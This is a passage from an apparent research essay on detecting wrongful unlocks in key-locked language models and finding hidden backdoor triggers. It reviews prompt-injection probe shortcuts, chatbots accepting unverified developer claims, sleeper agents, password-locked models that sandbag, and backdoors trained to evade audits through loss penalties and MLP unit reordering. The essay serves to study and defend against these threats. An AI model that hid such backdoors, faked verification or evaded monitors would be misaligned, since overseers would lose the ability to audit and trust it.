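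The operator can label the model's state as locked or unlocked only on restricted questions, because the model answers ordinary ones in both states. If the model combines key and topic before it answers, as Anthropic's sleeper agent did with year and topic, an ordinary question may not produce an unlocked state. This matters little, because someone with a stolen key gains nothing from using it on ordinary questions.

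### Comparing the state with a record

An unlocked state is not suspicious in itself, because every authorised user produces it. The useful alarm is a mismatch with the record:

| | Record shows permission | Record shows no permission |
|---|---|---|
| **Model unlocked** | Normal use | Wrongful unlock |
| **Model locked** | Authorised user refused | Normal refusal |

The record of who is authorised has to come from somewhere other than the prompt, such as the user's login session. If the software marks a user as authorised whenever the correct key appears, someone with a leaked key gets a matching record and raises no alarm. If the record comes from the login, the monitor can detect that the model is unlocked for an account without permission. It would still miss a thief who takes over an authorised account.

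The model cannot supply the record itself. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told five chatbots that the user was one of their developers, and all five rejected the bare claim. They then asked each one to verify the claim with questions of its own. Claude refused to run such a test, and ChatGPT asked questions but concluded that it could not verify the user. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote a test, graded answers prepared from public information and accepted the user as a developer. Abbas and Xu define the failure as a mismatch:

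$$\mathrm{Auth}_{\text{ext}}(U,R) = 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathrm{Auth}_{M}(U,R) = 1$$

Here *U* is the user and *R* is the claimed role. Auth<sub>ext</sub> is 1 if an outside system has confirmed the role, and Auth<sub>M</sub> is 1 if the model's output treats the role as confirmed. The study reports one outcome per model and uses only the output text, whereas a monitor would estimate Auth<sub>M</sub> from activations.

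Qwen and Mistral also produced answers stating that the "Verified" label gave the user no new access. Since a model can accept a user's identity without unlocking anything, a probe for "this user is a developer" could raise alarms when the model won't give a restricted answer. A credential monitor should detect whether the model treats answering the request as permitted, rather than which identity it assigns to the user.

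### Rare events and false alarms

Wrongful unlocks would probably be rare, so even a low false-alarm rate could bury the real ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are wrongful unlocks, and that the monitor catches 95 per cent of them. The other 999,900 requests can only produce false alarms:

| False-alarm rate | Wrongful unlocks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
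|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | About 100 | About 49% |

In general, if π is the share of requests that are wrongful unlocks, *t* the share of those caught and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Half the alarms are correct when *f* is about π*t*, which here is just under 0.01 per cent.

AUROC differs little between these two false-alarm rates. Under the bell-curve model that explained the success of Anthropic's probe, catching 95 per cent of cases corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.9975 at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and about 0.9999 at 0.01 per cent. A probe with a nearly perfect AUROC could therefore be wrong in 99 of every 100 alarms. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate was below 0.01 per cent, an operator would also need to test roughly 30,000 independent legitimate requests without a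 single false alarm.

These figures assume that the monitor uses the record. If 50,000 of the million requests were authorised unlocks, a monitor that relied on the unlocked state alone would also flag about 47,500 of them. Even at the lower false-alarm rate, only about one alarm in 500 would then be for a wrongful unlock.

### What prompt-injection probes learned

Researchers have examined false alarms more closely in monitors for indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Anthropic runs probes for these attacks in many of its products, as a fast first filter that passes suspicious items to a slower check.

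Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested probes on six open-weight models working as agents in simulated banking, office, messaging and travel applications. The standard evaluation compares moments when the agent has just read an injection with other moments from the same attacked runs. They fitted a simple classifier to seven statistics about the conversation, four describing the agent's position in it and three describing text lengths. The classifier used neither the model's activations nor any of the words, yet it scored between 0.91 and 0.98 AUROC, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes.

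They then built harder comparisons. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" keeps the injection's formatting but contains a harmless notice, for instance that a planning review has moved to Friday. They also tried harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Finally, they trained a new classifier with twins and look-alikes added as negative examples, and with plain-text attacks added as positive ones. The table gives the median share of each kind of text that the probes flagged at the default threshold:

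| Text | Standard probe, familiar applications | Retrained, familiar | Standard probe, new applications | Retrained, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

Most of the improvement came from the data. When trained on the standard examples, the new classifier still flagged 59 per cent of twins and 95 per cent of look-alikes in familiar applications. The retrained probe missed many more plain-text attacks in new applications, so removing the shortcuts did not give it a fully general way to recognise injections.

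At the default threshold, the shortcuts sent many more texts to the slower check. Assuming that 1 per cent of texts contained attacks, the standard probe sent 315,000 of every million to that check in familiar applications, compared with 74,000 for the retrained probe. A stricter threshold made much of the problem harder to see. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of normal traffic in the training applications, the standard probe still flagged 22 per cent of look-alikes, compared with 2 per cent for the retrained probe. An operator who tested only on normal traffic might not notice the shortcut until harmless look-alikes became common.

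Separating attacks from their twins did not always require activations. A classifier that counted words and word pairs in the latest text, trained on the same improved data, did it at least as well as the probe. But its threshold transferred badly to new applications, where it caught only 38 per cent of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while the probe caught 82 per cent.

An earlier study, *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026), found similar shortcuts in an agent that reads web pages and screenshots. Four numbers, including how much longer the attack had made the prompt, were enough to get a perfect score on two kinds of text injection. A probe on the activations scored only 0.71 and 0.77 on them. For attacks shown as a banner in a screenshot, a probe scored 0.998 against clean pages but could not reliably distinguish a malicious banner from one filled with gibberish.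 That comparison used only 20 malicious banners, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

### Controls for a credential probe

A probe trained on prompts with and without a key could take the same shortcuts. Every positive example contains the key's tokens, and a key at the start of the prompt also makes the prompt longer and moves the question to a later position. The probe could use any of these cues to score very well without learning anything about the unlocked state.

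Matched controls would expose this. Each would use the same restricted question, with the label taken from what the model does rather than from the string in the prompt:

| What replaces the valid key | Model's response | Correct reading | What a wrong reading suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of the same length | Refuses | Locked | The probe reads length or position |
| Similar key that the model rejects | Refuses | Locked | The probe reads the key's format |
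| Similar key that the model accepts | Answers | Unlocked | The probe reads the exact text |
| Real key quoted where it has no effect | Refuses | Locked | The probe reads the key's text anywhere |

The operator should add some of these cases to the training data and keep others for testing, with different questions and strings in each set. The operator should also report how well a plain string match and the prompt's length perform on the same test. If the string match does as well as the probe even on similar keys, there is little reason to read the activations.

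A jailbroken model may answer a restricted question without a key, perhaps through a different internal mechanism from the one a key triggers. An operator who wants to catch every unauthorised answer should count these cases as positives, while one who wants to detect misuse of the key should test them separately.

A stricter control would change the model's internal state while keeping the text fixed. In a lock like those of Tan and colleagues, a researcher could leave the password out of the prompt, reset the activation at one layer to its unlocked value, and run the probe at a later layer. If the model now answers correctly but the probe's output is still "locked", the probe's output depends on the text rather than the state. The probe must be at a later layer than the edit because otherwise the edit could raise its score directly.

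### Searching for a trigger nobody declared

A probe that detects the declared key well may miss a second key, which a supplier of training data could have planted. An auditor can look for a second key by comparing the model with the base model it was fine-tuned from. When both models process the same prompts, much of what they compute in common cancels out in the comparison, leaving mainly what fine-tuning changed.

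Kumar compared two ways of doing this on the small model with the 2024 trigger. The difference SAE is the autoencoder trained on activation differences, while the crosscoder receives both models' activations and has to reconstruct both. Kumar scored the best feature from each by multiplying its F1 by one minus its false-positive rate. At layer 18, the difference SAE scored 0.40, while the crosscoder scored 0.01 after LoRA training and zero after full fine-tuning. The crosscoder did better in only one case, scoring 0.235 at layer 26 after full fine-tuning. The change between the models accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in activations at layer 18, so representing it does little to reduce the crosscoder's reconstruction error.

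The score of 0.40 is less informative than it looks, because Kumar's threshold capped recall at 25 per cent, making 0.40 the highest possible score. Kumar also used labelled triggered prompts to pick the best feature from as many as 30,720. The experiment shows that a difference SAE can contain a feature for a known trigger in one model with 360 million parameters, but not how an auditor would find that feature without the labels.

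*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a search that needs no labels. An auditor takes a clean public model, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden part. The auditor then scores a new prompt *x* by how much the two models still differ across their layers:

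$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \big(1 - \cos(h_\ell^{\text{anchor}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x))\big)$$

The test ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by this score. A language model had rated how closely each group related to the hidden behaviour. nDCG compared the ranking with those ratings, giving more credit for relevant groups nearer the top and a value of 1 for a perfect order. Across eight backdoored models, the method's nDCG ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random orders. Most groups were general, but the researchers deliberately included a few close to the triggers, which makes the search easier than it would be in practice.

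One of the eight triggers closely resembles a role credential. The model gave politically slanted answers only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts about education policy and prompts claiming to come from a civil rights lawyer both ranked near the top, though neither condition alone reliably produced the slant. An auditor could therefore have guessed both conditions.

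The method gives little help in finding an arbitrary string such as SudoLM's key, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. For two models that responded to memorised suffixes, the method ranked groups of harmful requests highest, which revealed tampering with refusal but not the suffix. For a password-locked Gemma model, ordinary multiple-choice questions stood out strongly because the model underperformed on them without the password. A credentialed model also shows its trained refusals by default, so the method would probably find the restricted topic but not the key.

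Two further tests gave weaker results. On political censorship in two Chinese models, the scores were 0.30 and 0.22, against 0.16 for chance. For two of the backdoors, replacing the anchor with a model from another family lowered the score from about 0.75 to about 0.40. The researchers also trained one backdoor to evade the method. In the strongest version, the most relevant group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor worked on only 13 per cent of the prompts that should have triggered it.

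Other attempts at evasion cost the attacker much less. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared weights, activations and outputs with the base model for five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One backdoor made the model bring up whales whenever a code appeared. They also trained a version with a penalty for giving whale-related words any noticeable probability on prompts without the code. The table shows how highly each comparison ranked the best whale-related word among 72,558 candidates:

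| What the auditor compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 1st | 8,582nd |
| Activations | 131st | 13,983rd |
| Activations, allowing for later layers | 2nd | 368th |
| Weights, allowing for later layers | 1st | 1st |

The comparisons of outputs and activations used ordinary text, so they depended on traces that the penalty removed. The weight comparison searches for the directions that fine-tuning taught the model to write, which are still present when the behaviour is inactive. An attacker can hide those too by reordering the units inside MLP blocks. This makes the weights look different everywhere without changing what the model computes, and no single comparison withstood both this attack and the penalty.

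Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. Their method for finding triggers in the weights ranked the trigger just as highly in these controls. The method can therefore flag a string that the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning but that doesn't change its behaviour, so an auditor still has to test each candidate.

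Searching the weights seems better suited to an arbitrary key, because it doesn't rely on prompts with a similar meaning. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) measured how strongly the changes to early layers acted on each token in the vocabulary, relative to several clean fine-tunes of the same base model. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When Khilar trained the backdoor with a penalty on this measurement, the method failed every time and the backdoor still worked on every test prompt. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the backdoor working 97 per cent of the time, so finding the trigger this way does not locate the mechanism.

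The operator of a credentialed model already knows one of its triggers, the declared key. Before relying on a method to find undeclared triggers, the operator can check whether it finds this key. If it doesn't, its failure to find other triggers is very weak evidence that no others exist. Finding the key would be only modest reassurance about the method, because the key's developer had no reason to hide it from the search.
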